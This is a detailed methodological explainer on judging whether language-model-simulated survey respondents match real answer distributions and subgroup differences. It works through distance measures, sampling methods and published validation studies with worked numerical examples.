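Most American states don't publish voters' race, so companies that sell voter lists estimate it from clues such as name and address. TargetSmart, one of these companies, gives each voter a probability for each of five racial or ethnic categories, then labels nearly all voters with their most probable category. North Carolina asks voters their race when they register, so Dong and colleagues could compare the labels with voters' own answers.

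Counting the labels gave 28.2% fewer African-American voters than had identified themselves as such, a shortfall of more than 400,000 out of about 1.45 million. The count of white voters was 10.1% too high. Part of the African-American shortfall came from the probabilities, which were too low for that group overall. Adding them up would have left the count 16.3% short. Taking the most probable label added another 11.9 percentage points to the shortfall.

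Labelling each voter with their most likely category is the mode predictor again. If 100 voters each have a 40% chance of being Black and a 60% chance of being white, about 40 of them are Black, but all 100 are labelled white. A small group is rarely anyone's most likely category, so this method undercounts it almost everywhere. In 48 of the 50 states, TargetSmart's labels gave fewer voters of colour than its own probabilities implied. Dong and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 40% of the voters given a 40% chance of belonging to a group do belong to it. Better probabilities reduce the problem, but it is only certain to disappear when they identify every voter's group with certainty.

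Their remedy is to label all the voters together instead of one at a time. They add up each label's probabilities across voters to find how many voters should get that label. Then, among the assignments that match those counts, they choose the one with the highest total probability. Some voters get their second most likely label, but these are usually voters whose top two labels were almost equally likely.

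| | Labels matching self-reported race | Total gap between labelled and true shares |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 84.4% | 15.0 points |
| Joint assignment | 84.1% | 7.4 points |
| Random draw for each voter | 77.6% | 7.4 points |

The gap here is the sum of the errors over all categories. Joint assignment removed the bias that came from choosing labels and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The remaining 7.4 points come from the probabilities, and no method of choosing labels from those probabilities alone can reliably fix them.

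Joint assignment does not make random draws unnecessary, because it can match the overall distribution and still get the groups wrong. Dong and colleagues prove that a method which treats voters one at a time, as random draws do, can always be beaten on accuracy and overall distribution together, unless it just takes the most probable label. But their theorem covers only the distribution for the whole file. In the running example, a joint assignment with 600 yes answers would give yes to all 500 people in group A and to 100 people in group B. Agreement would be 68%, compared with the perfect simulator's 60%, and the total would be exactly right. Group A would still be at 100% yes instead of 80%, and group B at 20% instead of 40%.

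Forcing the totals to be right within each group as well brings agreement back down to 60%, because people in the same group have the same probabilities, so the method can't pick out the close calls. In North Carolina, matching the totals within every county lowered accuracy only to 83.4%, since voters in the same county have different names and therefore different probabilities. Even there, the analyst has to say in advance which groups matter. Random draws get every group right on average, including groups nobody thought to check, as long as the probabilities are right for them. Dong and colleagues recommend draws for that purpose, but where possible they would use the probabilities directly instead of labels.

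Some users need the best guess for each person. For example, a campaign that can send each voter only one of two leaflets should choose using the likelier label. But counting those labels can give a misleading estimate of the makeup of the state's population.

### Prompts that raised agreement

Huang and Lee looked for the same conflict in simulated surveys by changing the prompt and scoring both the individual answers and their distribution. They used 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, with profiles containing sex, age, education, income, religion and party. The targets were answers to two questions: whether vaccines are safe, on a five-point scale, and how much confidence the person had in the federal government to ensure the safety of COVID-19 vaccines, on a three-point scale.

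GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash answered for each person under six prompts, which varied in where party appeared in the profile (first, middle or last) and in whether the prompt was a casual description addressed to "you" or a formal survey record with the facts in a list. Each model answered each prompt three times at a temperature of 0.2, and Huang and Lee kept the most frequent answer.

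They scored agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a miss by the square of its distance on the scale. It can be written as

weighted kappa = 1 − MSE / D

where MSE is the average squared difference between simulated and real answers, and D is what that average would be if the two were unrelated. D is the variance of the real answers, plus the variance of the simulated ones, plus the squared difference between their means. So there are two ways to raise the score: make smaller errors, or spread the simulated answers more widely. Suppose the real answers have a variance of 0.6, the simulated ones 0.3, and the MSE is 0.54. With equal means, kappa is 1 − 0.54/0.9 = 0.40. If a new prompt raises the simulated variance to 0.5 and the MSE to 0.60, kappa becomes 1 − 0.60/1.1, or about 0.45. The errors grew and the score improved.

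Huang and Lee made four comparisons between prompts for each model and question, 24 in all. Weighted kappa rose in 23 of them, though only seven of the gains were clear after correcting for the number of comparisons. Squared error also rose in eight of the 23. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa on the government question rose by 0.073 when party came first in a formal prompt, while its average absolute error did not change.

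Huang and Lee compared distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale steps that answers must move for one distribution to match another. Formal prompts raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa on the government question by 0.046, averaged over the three positions of party, but moved its distribution 0.036 steps further from the human one. That shift was small compared with the existing distance of about 0.37 steps, but it held up when they rewrote the formal prompt in two other ways, and when they used one randomly chosen answer per person instead of the most frequent. In a follow-up experiment, the formal wording made the distribution worse, while the list layout improved it and accounted for the higher agreement.

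But this was the exception. Of the 24 comparisons, 17 showed a clear change in the distribution, and 15 of those changes were improvements. The two that got worse both came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with formal prompts on the government question, and they share some data. On vaccine safety, putting party first in a formal prompt brought all three models 0.13 to 0.31 steps closer to the human distribution, without any clear gain in kappa.

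Agreement and distribution probably improved together so often because the models began with large errors that hurt both. Under the basic prompt, GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent would agree that vaccines are safe, but 30% did not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, but only 4% did. Huang and Lee also fitted an ordinary statistical model to the same six facts and took its most probable answer for each person. This model also always chose the likeliest answer, but its probabilities were decent. Its answers were 0.16 steps from the human distribution on vaccine safety and 0.08 on the government question, while the language models' answers were between 0.18 and 0.67 steps away. Most of the language models' error therefore seems to have come from wrong probabilities and not from taking the likeliest answer.

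If that is right, the conflict should get worse as simulators get better. A model with the wrong probabilities for Republicans can improve on both measures by correcting them. Once a model has the right probabilities for each profile, it can raise its agreement only by sharpening them, as in the temperature table, and any sharpening moves its distribution away from the truth.

The evidence comes from only two questions and 340 people, and Huang and Lee chose their four comparisons after seeing the results. They also reran the basic prompt and the original formal one a month or two later, under the same model names. No model's kappa moved by more than 0.043, but on vaccine safety, GPT-5.4-mini's distribution under the basic prompt moved 0.085 steps closer to the human one and Claude Sonnet 4.6's moved 0.044 steps away. The data can't distinguish model updates from ordinary variation between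 runs. Even giving income as a bracket instead of an exact figure shifted the two models' distributions by more than 0.1 steps in opposite directions, with no clear change in kappa, so a team that monitored only agreement would have missed this shift and the one between runs.

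## How are overall answer distributions compared?

For each question, a test of the aggregate distribution compares the share of simulated respondents who chose each answer with the share of human respondents who did, regardless of who gave which answer.

Most such tests follow a procedure that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) set out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They wanted to know which Americans' views were closest to those of nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, so they built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls.

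### The test, step by step

The human answers have to be weighted first, because some kinds of people answer surveys more readily than others. Suppose the pollster in the running example had reached 700 people from group A and only 300 from group B. Then 560 + 120 = 680 of the 1,000 would say yes, or 68%. Weighting each person in group A by 0.71 and each person in group B by 1.67 brings the figure back to 60%. Without the weights, a perfect simulator with the right mix of groups would seem eight points off. Hou and Wang (2026) point out in their review, *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, that a comparison with unweighted answers only tests a simulator against the people who happened to respond. If each simulated answer stands for one respondent, it should carry that respondent's weight too.

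To get each model's answer distribution, Santurkar and colleagues gave it the question with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter being its next token. They left out the option of refusing to answer, rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and compared refusal rates separately.

"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" compares language models' answers to survey questions with those of the US public. It measures the distance between the two answer distributions for each question, converts it to a score from 0 to 1, and averages the scores over all the questions. On most topics, the models were about as far from the US public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. One of the models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, put approval of Joe Biden above 99%.

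Averaging over all questions can hide large distances on topics with few questions. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are about politics, with a distance of 0.10 each, and 20 are about religion, with a distance of 0.40 each. The plain average is 0.16, but averaging within each topic and then across topics gives 0.25. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (Jian, Mou and colleagues, 2026) simulates the populations of 59 countries and averages by topic first so that topics with many questions don't dominate.

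### Measuring the distance

Three distances are in common use. Let p(k) be the share of humans who chose option k and q(k) the share of simulated people who did. **Total variation distance** is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

Total variation distance is the smallest share of answers that must change for two distributions to match. It does not measure how far each answer has to move along a scale.

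**Wasserstein distance**, the measure Huang and Lee used, does count the scale steps. If the steps are equal, it can be computed from running totals. Let P(k) be the share of humans who chose option k or lower, and Q(k) the same for the simulated people. Then

W = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

**Jensen-Shannon distance** comes from information theory. Let m(k) be the average of p(k) and q(k). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

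JS = ½ Σ p(k) log₂(p(k)/m(k)) + ½ Σ q(k) log₂(q(k)/m(k))

and the distance is its square root. To see what the divergence measures, flip a fair coin to choose either the human or the simulated sample, then draw one answer from it. The divergence is the amount of information, from 0 to 1 bit, that the answer gives about which sample it came from.

Suppose that humans' answers on a five-point scale split 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. Here is how five simulated surveys would score:

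| Simulated answers (%) | Difference from the humans | Total variation | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 30 / 40 / 20 / 10 | 10 points moved from option 1 to 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0 / 20 / 40 / 20 / 20 | 10 points moved from option 1 to 5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 10 / 30 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 10 points moved from option 3 to 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 / 20 | every option equally likely | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
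| 0 / 0 / 100 / 0 / 0 | everyone picks the middle | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

The first two rows have the same total variation, although in one of them a tenth of the population has moved from one end of the scale to the other. Wasserstein distance is four times as large for that row, which is why Santurkar and colleagues chose it. They note that if every human answered "A great deal", total variation would be the same for a model that always said "A fair amount" as for one that always said "Not at all". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for using Wasserstein distance on agree-disagree scales. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* uses it for numerical decisions such as order quantities, and also separates the error in the mean from the error in the spread.

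Jensen-Shannon distance is nearly the same in the first two rows but less than half as large in the third, where every option gets some simulated answers. In the first two rows, no simulated respondent picks option 1, so anyone who does must be human. This makes the Jensen-Shannon distance larger than for a simulator that picks options at random, even though the random simulator has twice the total variation.

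Wasserstein distance requires ordered answer options, which a question about which candidate someone voted for doesn't have. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) therefore uses Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered options and Wasserstein distance for ordered ones. When the final option didn't fit the order, such as "Neither", Santurkar and colleagues placed it at the average position of the others.

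OpinionQA turns the Wasserstein distance into a score by dividing it by the largest possible value, which is 4 on a five-point scale, and subtracting the result from 1. The random simulator in the table then scores 0.90, and the one where everyone picks the middle scores 0.80, so a score of 0.8 may mean very little. In OpinionQA's breakdown by political ideology, ada, an OpenAI model with no training on human feedback, had the highest score for every group, 0.79 to 0.82. The much more capable text-davinci-003 scored 0.66 to 0.72. Ada may simply have spread its answers widely. Hou and Wang describe a 2024 study in which many models' answers moved toward an even split once the order of the options was randomised. Reporting the random simulator's score alongside the model's would make this easy to check.

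*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the GlobalOpinionQA dataset and compared answer distributions on it using Jensen-Shannon distance. The dataset has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The paper's formula for each country's distribution divides the number of people who chose an option by the number who answered, without weights. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a later study of Asian public opinion, applies the survey's weights.

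Durmus and colleagues also looked at single questions. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, Anthropic's model gave "A strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of people in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose it. An average over 2,556 questions would not show these gaps.

Scores from different studies are hard to compare, partly because JSD can stand for either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance. Durmus and colleagues subtract the distance from 1, while Jian and colleagues subtract the divergence. With base-2 logarithms in both cases, the first row of the table would score 0.76 by Durmus and colleagues' method and 0.94 by Jian and colleagues' method.

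### When two measures disagree

Two measures can also give opposite verdicts on the same simulation. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* reports a case from computer security. Its researchers asked six models to reproduce the answers of 20 practitioners who handle security alarms, and scored the results on Jensen-Shannon divergence and on chi-square divergence. Chi-square takes the squared difference on each option and divides it by the human share:

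χ² = Σ (q(k) − p(k))² / p(k)

The models' answer distributions looked close to the practitioners' on Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most were far from them on chi-square. The researchers attribute this to the models getting the general shape right but giving too much probability to rare options, where chi-square magnifies errors because it divides by a small number.

A hypothetical question shows how large this effect can be. The practitioners split 50%, 45% and 5% over three options, and a model gives 40%, 35% and 25%. Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.06, so one minus the divergence gives a score of 0.94. Chi-square is 0.84, and 0.80 of that comes from the third option. The researchers converted chi-square to a score with 1/(1 + χ²), which gives 0.54 here.

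Both scores are correct. The model put a fifth of the answers on the wrong options, and chi-square weights an error on a rare option far more heavily than the same error on a common one. That may be the right emphasis for a user who needs to know how many people hold an unusual view. But 5% of 20 practitioners is one person, and if that person had chosen differently, the human share would have been zero and chi-square would have had no finite value. With so few respondents, I would trust total variation more than either of these.

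The choice of measure can reverse a ranking of models. Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tested two small open-weight models on World Values Survey questions without special training. Qwen3-4B was closer to the human answers than Llama3-8B on Wasserstein distance (0.084 against 0.097) but much further away on Jensen-Shannon divergence (0.417 against 0.251). Reporting only the most flattering measure could make either model look better, so researchers need to choose the measure before they see the results.

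### Why a high correlation shows less

Many validation studies report a correlation instead of a distance. They average the answers to each question, or in each experimental condition, and check whether the simulated averages rise and fall with the human ones.

Correlation doesn't change if every simulated average is shifted by the same amount or multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose the human yes shares on five questions are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, and the simulated shares are 70%, 75%, 80%, 85% and 90%. The correlation is 1, but the simulated shares are 30 points too high on average and show a majority for yes on every question. If each question were about a different product, a client who only wants to know which product is most popular would still get the right answer.

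Surveys with the same average can also have very different spreads of answers. The 10/20/40/20/10 split of human answers has an average of 3. A survey in which everyone picks 3 has the same average, but its Wasserstein distance from the human answers is 0.8 steps. If half the people pick 1 and half pick 5, the average is again 3 and the distance is 1.2 steps. A small Wasserstein distance does guarantee a similar average, because the averages can't differ by more than the average number of steps the answers have to move.

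Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) use both correlation and distance in *Beyond Averages*. In a 2010 experiment, Korean shoppers had said whether they would buy instant noodles under 12 promotions, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would buy. Ten models answered the same questions. For the number of packs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's averages had the highest correlation with the human averages, 0.77, but its answers had a Wasserstein distance of 1.47 packs from the human distribution. A predictor that ignored the promotion and always gave the shoppers' overall distribution had zero correlation but a distance of 0.64 packs, smaller than any model's.

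The models did better on brands. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had a high correlation (0.96) and also matched the distribution closely, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014, compared with 0.074 for the predictor that ignored the promotion.

Correlation can also make a simulator look worse than it is. About 95% of the shoppers would buy some noodles under any promotion, so there was hardly any variation to predict. Four models predicted a purchase every time, which left their correlations undefined, but their predictions were off by only about five points.

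### Three ways to get the model's distribution

All of these comparisons depend on how the researcher obtains the model's distribution. Santurkar and colleagues read token probabilities, which give the whole distribution in one call. Researchers can also draw many answers and count them, or ask the model to state the percentages. Jian and colleagues found that, in their setting, token probabilities agreed closely with the answers models wrote out as text, so the two methods were interchangeable there, though both could still misrepresent how people answer.

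Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compared the methods directly in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. In their first test, the prompt gave a biased coin's probability of heads, but the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens "H" and "T" were far from the stated ones. The model did much better when it wrote out 30 flips in a row or stated the percentages.

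They then asked models for the opinions of particular groups, using questions from OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new survey of how likely people were to read 235 books. The table shows the average total variation distance from the real group's answers:

| Method | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.55 | 0.50 | not reported |
| 30 answers written in one reply | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
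| Stated percentages | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The token probabilities scored worse than giving every option the same probability, which scored 0.36. Most of the probability was on one or two options. Adjusting the temperature lowered GPT-4's score to 0.27, but Llama's only to 0.47.

A model can describe a distribution more accurately than it can draw from it. Meister and colleagues call this difference, shown in the last two rows, the knowledge-to-simulation gap. Some of the gap is random error, because thirty draws from the right distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average. Claude Opus's error when describing the distribution was 0.23. If the two errors combine as independent errors usually do, the total is about 0.25. The measured error for its draws was 0.33, so random error leaves most of the gap unexplained.

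Even the stated percentages weren't very accurate. GPT-4 had a distance of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for crowd workers who guessed the groups' opinions on two of the three question sets. As Meister and colleagues point out, nobody would base a social survey on people's guesses about what others think.

The gap persists in newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on a personality questionnaire. GPT-5.6 Sol's Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 0.88 when it answered as individual people with given demographics, and 0.39 when it stated the distribution in one reply. For Claude Opus 5, the distances were 0.73 and 0.36. Resampling the human answers gave a distance of about 0.26, so the stated distributions were fairly close to the best that anyone could expect.

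Centaur-70B, a model fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed the opposite pattern, with a distance of 0.43 when it answered as individuals and 0.78 when it stated percentages. The gap seems to depend on how a model was trained, and training on human choices may close it.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) found a similar contrast with travel destinations. When asked for one destination at a time, a model repeatedly named the same few, while its stated distribution covered about 35. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions was more than 0.6, out of a maximum of 1.

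### What each method leaves out

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison so far. It tests eight ways of producing answers, using 32 million simulated responses from ten open-weight models. The questions covered voting in the United States and Germany and American views on social change, and the simulated people had profiles based on real respondents. The researchers averaged the simulated answers within groups, such as women or people from one state, and compared each average with the real group's answers.

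Asking the model to state percentages matched the overall answer distributions best on average across the four surveys. On the 2017 German election survey, this lowered the total variation distance by 0.22 compared with reading the first token's probabilities. On the 2016 American survey, the improvement was only 0.03 and not statistically clear. Having the model reason before it answered didn't consistently help. The best method for matching individuals was to make the model pick one option from a fixed list, so the ranking of methods depended on the test.

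This study also showed other weaknesses of token probabilities. A model may begin with "My answer is", in which case the first token doesn't indicate its choice. Some providers reveal only the 20 most likely tokens, and answers several tokens long need extra calculation. The answers also changed with the format when Ahnert and colleagues asked the same questions with the options in normal or reversed order, and with or without letters. Agreement between the versions, corrected for chance, was 0.27 for the largest models' token probabilities and 0.74 when those models picked from a fixed list.

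Repeated draws produce survey-like data, with one answer for each simulated person. They take more compute, and a small number of draws will miss rare answers. They also reflect the model's tendency, seen in tests by Jang and colleagues, to repeat its most likely answer.

If a model states only that 60% of the public would say yes, there are no individual answers to show how women over 60 responded, or whether the people who said yes to one question also said yes to another. Hou and Wang classify such a reply as a forecast of the total, which becomes a set of records only when someone adds a rule for sampling from it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* uses both a distribution prompt and a single-answer prompt, which serve different needs for the same reason.

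A researcher can get some of the benefits of both by asking for percentages separately for each profile, then having an ordinary random number generator draw that person's answer. If the model stated 80% for group A and 40% for group B, the result would be the perfect simulator. Meister and colleagues recommend an outside sampler of this kind for models with a large gap. However, drawing each answer separately loses any link between a person's answers that the profile doesn't explain.

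### What a perfect score can hide

In the running example, the test correctly flags the mode predictor, whose total variation distance from the human answers is 0.10. But the marginal copier matches the overall shares as well as the perfect simulator does, so its distance from the human answers is zero on every measure, apart from random error.

A language model could behave like the marginal copier without anyone intending it. Pew publishes the overall results of its polls, and a model trained on them could repeat the totals for every profile. Moon and colleagues chose their noodle experiment partly because its data had never been public, and Ahnert and colleagues included a 2025 election that took place after most of their models' training data was collected. Fresh data rules out memorised totals, but a model that correctly predicted the new totals and gave them to every profile would still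 pass. This is because the distances in this section compare only overall shares, which can be the same whether or not the groups differ.

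## Do simulated subgroups answer like the real ones?

The marginal copier passes any test of the overall shares, so researchers also need a subgroup test. They first measure the distance between the human and simulated answers within each group, using the same measures as for the whole sample. Then they compare the gaps between groups to see whether the simulated groups differ from each other as much as the real ones do.

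| | Yes in group A | Yes in group B | Gap | Yes overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |
| Perfect simulator | 80% | 40% | 40 points | 60% |
| Mode predictor | 100% | 0% | 100 points | 50% |
| Marginal copier | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 60% |

On a yes/no question, total variation distance is the difference between the two yes shares. The mode predictor's distance is 0.20 in group A and 0.40 in group B, and the marginal copier's is 0.20 in both. The copier gets the overall yes share exactly right but wouldn't help a company decide which group to advertise to.

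People often run simulated surveys to study particular groups. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, a draft paper on policy opinions, write that supporters see the ability to study rare groups as one of the method's main advantages. Their human data came from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey in which 121 of 17,673 respondents were Black Republicans. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people would include about seven, while a simulator can produce as many as the client wants.

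### Errors that cancel

The overall yes share is the average of the group shares, weighted by the size of each group. If the simulated sample has the right mix of groups, the same is true of the errors:

overall error = Σ w(g) × error(g)

where w(g) is group g's share of the population. The marginal copier is 20 points too low in group A and 20 too high in group B, so its overall error is 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0. The mode predictor's is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−40) = −10.

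Errors in opposite directions offset each other, so the overall error can't be larger than the average size of the group errors. A large overall error therefore means that at least one group has a large error, but group errors can also be large when the overall error is small.

Shor and colleagues gave language models the profile of each survey respondent and asked for that person's view on 30 policy questions, such as whether to ban assault rifles. Their results cover 31 models. These are the median errors, in percentage points, of two of them:

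| | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10.4 | 8.4 | 14.7 | 24.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash was among the four best models when judged on the totals but among the three worst on the three party groups, where GPT-4.1 nano was the best. A researcher who checked only the totals would have chosen the wrong model for any question about parties.

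In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, written for Verasight, which sells human surveys, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) report a similar pattern. They drew 1,000 artificial Americans from census records and used statistical models to assign each a party, an ideology and a 2024 vote. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each answer to 16 questions. The average error was 6.6 points for the whole sample, but 13.8 for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Nearly half of the error within the party groups cancelled out when they were combined.

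The system's totals were close to the real results on the most familiar questions. It missed approval of President Trump by 2.1 points and the congressional vote by 1.8, about as much as two real polls of that size would differ. But its Democrats were not left-leaning enough and its Republicans not right-leaning enough. Because the two parties are similar in size, these errors largely offset each other in the totals. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the overall error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

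### Right gap, wrong level

Group errors have two parts, which need separate measures. The level error is how far the groups are off on average, and the gap error is the simulated gap minus the real one. With two groups of equal size,

error in A = level error + ½ × gap error

error in B = level error − ½ × gap error

The mode predictor has a level error of −10 and a gap error of +60. The marginal copier has a level error of zero and a gap error of −40.

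Another simulator might give 55% yes in group A and 15% in group B. Its gap between the groups is exactly right, but both shares are 25 points too low. Its average group error is 25 points, compared with 20 for the marginal copier, which uses no information about the groups. Adding 25 points to each of its shares would remove the error, whereas adding a constant to the copier's shares would not reduce its error. Ranking the two by average error alone puts the copier first, which is the wrong order for anyone interested in differences between groups.

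With many groups, a researcher can use the average error to check the level, the correlation between simulated and human group averages to check the order of the groups, and the ratio of the standard deviations of those averages to check the size of the gaps.

Alexander Doudkin found a similar real case in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026). He works for Minds AI Labs and discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, though the paper's main results count against the usual way of validating them. Each simulated person had four characteristics, such as gender, age, region and education, and answered questions that allowed more than one answer.

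Doudkin first compared model estimates with the published totals. Asking a model directly what share of the population would choose each option gave an average error of 6.27 points. Panels of up to 500 simulated people, each choosing their own answers, had an average error of 12.39 points and did worse in all nine comparisons. When each simulated person instead gave a probability for every option, the average error was 5.34 points after a correction for questions that limited the number of choices, but a model can match published totals without simulating anyone.

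The next test used three narrow groups, each defined by all four characteristics, whose answers nobody had published, so the panel could not look them up. The question listed 13 life events, such as getting married or visiting an emergency room. Repeating the national figures for every group, as a marginal copier would, gave an error of 7.00 points, slightly lower than the direct question (7.47) and the better version of the panel (7.65).

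Doudkin then examined 30 more groups with two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The panels that stated probabilities were still less accurate than the national figures, with errors of 6.08 and 5.09 points compared with 4.85. But they got much of the order of the groups right. For a typical life event, the correlation between simulated and real differences among groups was 0.79 for one model and 0.86 for the other, though Doudkin had picked the groups to vary widely, which raises such correlations. The bigger problem was the overall level of the estimates, which had a typical bias of about 4.5 points per option.

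A level error is easy to correct with a few human results. Doudkin estimated one correction per option from ten groups and applied these corrections to the remaining groups, which lowered the errors to 4.42 and 2.77. These analyses were done after the first test gave disappointing results, and they leave out the statistical models that survey researchers normally use for small groups, so they can't show that a corrected panel is the best choice.

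The panels whose members chose their own answers had a more basic fault, in that the profile made no difference for most options. Only four or five of the 13 options varied between groups.

### Exaggerated and missing gaps

In September 2026, Pew tested digital twins by comparing AI-generated surveys with high-quality polls, and found large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The simulated respondents also exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). Four months earlier, Courtney Kennedy of Pew had warned that AI polling can stereotype groups, misrepresent Republican views and understate disagreement (*Pew Research warns AI generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026).

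A mode predictor would produce both the exaggerated differences and the near-universal answers, because it gives everyone in a group that group's most common answer. Groups with opposite majorities, as Democrats and Republicans often have, end up too far apart, while groups with the same majority answer look identical. If 80% of one group and 60% of another say yes, for example, the 20-point gap disappears.

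Some differences between subgroups disappeared in Doudkin's panels. In the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, 22.1% of people had visited an emergency room, but two of five models produced nobody who had, so their panels couldn't show a difference between old and young.

"Don't know" answers can disappear in the same way. In an earlier Verasight study, GPT-4o-mini answered as 1,500 people whose demographics and party it was given. Morris and colleagues report that it gave almost no "don't know" answers to a question about whether to limit local zoning rules, and put the wrong side ahead. Errors reached 30 points in small groups and averaged about 15 for Black and Hispanic respondents.

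In the study of policy opinions, Republicans had the largest median error of the three party groups for all 31 models except GPT-5 mini, which did slightly worse on independents. Shor and colleagues also placed each real and simulated person on a single scale, using their answers to all the questions. The simulated parties were further apart than the real ones for 26 of the 27 models compared, and for the typical commercial model the distance was more than three times the real one. A person's position on such a scale also depends on how consistent their answers are, so part of the exaggeration may come from simulated people whose answers are too consistent.

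Verasight found the opposite, with the simulated parties too close together. One possible reason is that Verasight averaged the probabilities the model stated, whereas Shor and colleagues had each simulated person take a side. If a model gives every simulated Republican a 70% chance of supporting a policy, averaging produces 70% support, but having each one take the likelier side produces 100%.

Verasight's profiles may also have contributed. Separate statistical models supplied each person's party, ideology and vote. If the system drew these independently, the sample would contain too many Republicans who had voted for Kamala Harris, and their answers would pull the Republican average toward the middle.

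### Regression for overlapping groups

People belong to many groups at once, so testing one grouping at a time can miss a simulator's mistakes. Suppose half of a population supports party R and half goes to church. Of the churchgoers, 70% support R, compared with 30% of everyone else. Real people who neither support R nor go to church have a 30% chance of answering yes to a survey question. Supporting R adds 30 percentage points to that chance, and going to church adds 20.

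Now suppose that a simulator pays no attention to church. It answers yes for 95% of R supporters and 15% of everyone else. Sorted by churchgoing, its answers are perfect:

| | Human answers | Simulated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Churchgoers | 71% | 71% |
| Everyone else | 39% | 39% |
| R supporters | 74% | 95% |
| Non-supporters | 36% | 15% |
| Everyone | 55% | 55% |

The simulated churchgoers answer like real ones because most of them support R, and the simulator exaggerates the effect of party by just enough to make up for the missing effect of churchgoing.

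A regression separates the effects of party and church by estimating how much each characteristic changes the answer among people who are alike on the others. The researcher can fit the same regression to the human and simulated answers and compare the coefficients. Here, the human coefficients are 30 points for party and 20 for church, and the simulated ones are 80 and 0. A regression can also compare dozens of groups compactly, but it only detects the effects that the researcher includes. If the gap between women and men depends on age, for example, the regression needs a separate term for the combination of age and gender.

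For yes/no answers, researchers often use logistic regression, whose coefficients are differences in log odds. In the running example, the odds of a yes are 4 to 1 in group A and 2 to 3 in group B, so the coefficient is ln(4 ÷ 0.67), or about 1.8. For the mode predictor, the odds are infinite in group A and zero in group B, so the coefficient has no finite value, which statisticians call complete separation.

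Shor and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared coefficients across all 30 questions. They switched to ordinary linear regression and left out simulated answers that were more than 90% unanimous. Leaving these out is convenient but removes some of the simulators' worst failures from the comparison. In the remaining results, Shor and colleagues found that the models relied heavily on party whatever the issue, with much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. Bisbee et al., in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, had earlier found that coefficients from ChatGPT's answers differed from those of human respondents with the same characteristics.

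### Thirty countries

Countries are subgroups large enough to measure well. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) simulated 685 respondents from each of 30 countries in the European Social Survey, using two small open-weight models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The 42 questions covered topics such as trust, immigration and health. Two random halves of the human sample ranked the countries almost identically, with a typical correlation of 0.98, so the human rankings had little noise.

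For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones. These are the median correlations for Qwen with different profiles:

| Profile | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Gender, age and birth year | −0.03 |
| The same, plus the country's name | 0.52 |
| The country's name alone | 0.52 |
| All 20 characteristics, including the country | 0.44 |

Nearly all of the match came from naming the country. Adding other facts about the respondents did not improve it, and adding education, occupation and income made it worse. Wang also tried naming the wrong country for every respondent. On questions with the scale in the usual direction, the correlation was 0.34 with the wrong country, 0.40 with no country and 0.56 with the right one. The model was therefore using the name, but naming the wrong country did not clearly move its answers toward that country's.

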